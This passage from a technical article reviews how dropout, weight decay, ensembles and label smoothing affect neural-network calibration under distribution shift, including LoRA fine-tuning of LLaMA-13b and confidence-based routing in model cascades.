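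Regression results are also less favourable to ensembles. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout tied on calibration for shifted tabular data. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found that an ensemble of ten was overconfident on a car-bumper benchmark, while Monte Carlo dropout was well calibrated and took a tenth as much computation to train. This version of dropout learned its rates from the data, which partly answers the objection about a fixed rate. However, the benchmark varied only two design parameters, and the ensemble's members might have disagreed more on more varied designs.

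### Dropout in training only

Most networks trained with dropout switch it off at test time, so these results don't apply to them directly. Ferianc and colleagues measured calibration for this ordinary use of dropout in their tuned comparison of noise methods. The table gives the ECE in per cent:

| Test data | Clean, no noise | Clean, dropout | Shifted, no noise | Shifted, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
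| TinyImageNet, corrupted | 16.4 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| TinyImageNet, sketches | 16.4 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 4.0 | 4.5 | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Street View house numbers, corrupted | 13.1 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 6.6 |
| Adult (table), corrupted | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

Dropout improved calibration on both clean and shifted data for the house numbers and the Adult table. On TinyImageNet, it reduced the error rate on clean images, corrupted images and sketches, but improved calibration only on the clean images. It doubled the expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted images and quadrupled it on sketches.

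The gain on house numbers also depended on the network, which was small and fully connected. When Ferianc and colleagues applied the same settings to a ResNet-18, dropout lowered the error on corrupted images from 9.2% to 8.2% but raised the ECE from 5.1% to 5.7%.

The results on house numbers and TinyImageNet probably differ because, without dropout, the first network was overconfident and the second underconfident. ECE measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the effect of label smoothing suggests the gap's direction. Label smoothing trains a network to make less confident predictions. It lowered the clean ECE on house numbers from 13.1% to 8.7% but raised it on TinyImageNet from 16.4% to 29.5%.

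A network that is underconfident on clean images can look well calibrated under shift, because its accuracy falls towards its low confidence as the images get harder, which shrinks the ECE. That would explain why the TinyImageNet network without dropout had a lower ECE on sketches than on clean images, and why label smoothing gave the lowest ECE on sketches, 5.3%.

### Fewer errors but more overconfidence

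On sketches, dropout made the TinyImageNet network more confident. Without dropout, the network was right 10.4% of the time and had an ECE of 8.7%. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 19%. With dropout, accuracy was 12.4% and the ECE was 34.7%. Underconfidence can account for at most 12.4 points of that ECE, because confidence can't fall below zero. The rest must be overconfidence, which puts average confidence between 22% and 47%.

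Dropout therefore raised accuracy on sketches by two points and confidence by more, possibly by nearly 30 points. This can happen when a regulariser helps a network learn features that work well on photographs. Training then makes the network confident whenever those features are present. A sketch can trigger some of the same features, but they are much less likely to lead to the right answer. The network stays confident because it has had no training examples that would lower its confidence.

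On corrupted images, dropout improved log loss from 3.90 to 3.69, so the gain in accuracy outweighed the worse calibration. On sketches, log loss rose from 4.68 to 5.48, which is worse than the 5.30 a network would score by giving all 200 categories equal probability.

Methods other than dropout have the same problem. AugMix lowered the ECE on clean TinyImageNet images to 4.9% but raised it to 15.8% on corrupted images and 20.1% on sketches. Across all the methods and combinations Ferianc and colleagues tested, the rankings by error on clean images and on sketches were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79. For ECE, the correlation was −0.40, so methods that were better calibrated on clean images tended to be worse calibrated on sketches.

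### What weight decay does to confidence

A classifier's confidence depends on the differences between its scores. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the confidence in the first is 98%. Halving both scores lowers it to 88%, and halving them again to 73%, without changing the predicted class. Weight decay limits confidence by shrinking the weights in the last layer, which shrinks the scores because that layer usually has no normalisation after it. Without weight decay, the weights would keep growing without limit once the network fits every training example, pushing confidence towards 100%.

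If weight decay only scales the scores, it works like temperature scaling and has the same limitation. Suppose a network has 97% confidence on every clean image but is right on 90% of them, and has 90% confidence on every foggy image but is right on 60% of them. Multiplying the scores by 0.63 lowers the confidence on clean images to 90%, which matches the accuracy, but lowers it on foggy images only to 80%, which is still 20 points too high. Stronger decay could correct the confidence on foggy images but would make the network underconfident on clean ones.

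### Very strong decay in language models

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied severe overconfidence in LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On some sets, the log loss on held-out questions grew dramatically during training. Even an ensemble of five fine-tuned models had a log loss of 4.04 on science and mathematics questions, whereas giving the four options equal probability would score 1.39.

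Strong weight decay did prevent the growth in log loss. The default value of 0.01 hardly helped, so Wang and colleagues used values from 100 to 1,000. With their learning rate of 0.00005, a decay of 1,000 shrinks a weight by 5% per step, enough to halve it in 14 steps if gradient updates don't offset the decay. The default would shrink it by only 0.05% over 1,000 steps, roughly the length of their runs on the smallest datasets.

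LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to the pretrained weights, and Wang and colleagues applied the strong decay only to B. This pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, which was well calibrated but often wrong. The results therefore come partly from keeping some of the pretrained model's lower confidence, not just from smaller scores. Strong decay on B also usually lowered accuracy. Applying it only to A didn't fix the overconfidence, and applying it to both matrices caused a large drop in accuracy.

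Monte Carlo dropout helped only slightly in these experiments, while an ensemble of the same size gave much larger gains in accuracy and calibration. Combining an ensemble with strong weight decay gave the best log loss. Ensembles also improved log loss and calibration on questions from subjects outside the fine-tuning data.

### When confidence decides which model answers

In a model cascade, a small model answers the inputs it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger one, so when its confidence is misplaced, it keeps inputs it should have passed on. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tested a cascade on CIFAR-10 that sent an image to the large model whenever the small model's confidence was below 70%. On clean images, the small model alone was 75.2% accurate and the large one 94.1%. The cascade sent about half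 of the images to the large model and reached 92.2% accuracy with about 60% of the large model's estimated carbon emissions.

Noise made the small model's confidence a poor guide to which images it should pass to the large model. Mitra and colleagues scored the routing on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, and the score fell from 0.69 on clean images to 0.35 on noisy ones. The large model was still much more accurate than the small one, so better routing would have raised the cascade's accuracy by about 19 points. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both models to about 10% accuracy or less, so better routing couldn't have helped.

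Gradual degradation caused a less visible failure. On sequences of 30 frames with growing blur, snow or other disturbances, the cascade passed on only 34% to 39% of the images, although they were harder than the clean ones. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. The predictions also changed less often from one frame to the next, so an operator monitoring only their stability would have thought the system was working better.

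Both models used ordinary weight decay in training, 0.0001 for the small one and 0.0005 for the large one, so decay at these strengths didn't prevent the failure. If stronger decay only shrank the small model's scores, more images would fall below the 70% threshold and go to the large model, which would raise accuracy but use more energy. It would do little to improve the choice of which images to send, because shrinking all scores by the same factor largely preserves the images' ranking by confidence. Monte Carlo dropout can change that ranking, but five passes would use five times the small model's computation, which works against the system's goal of saving energy.
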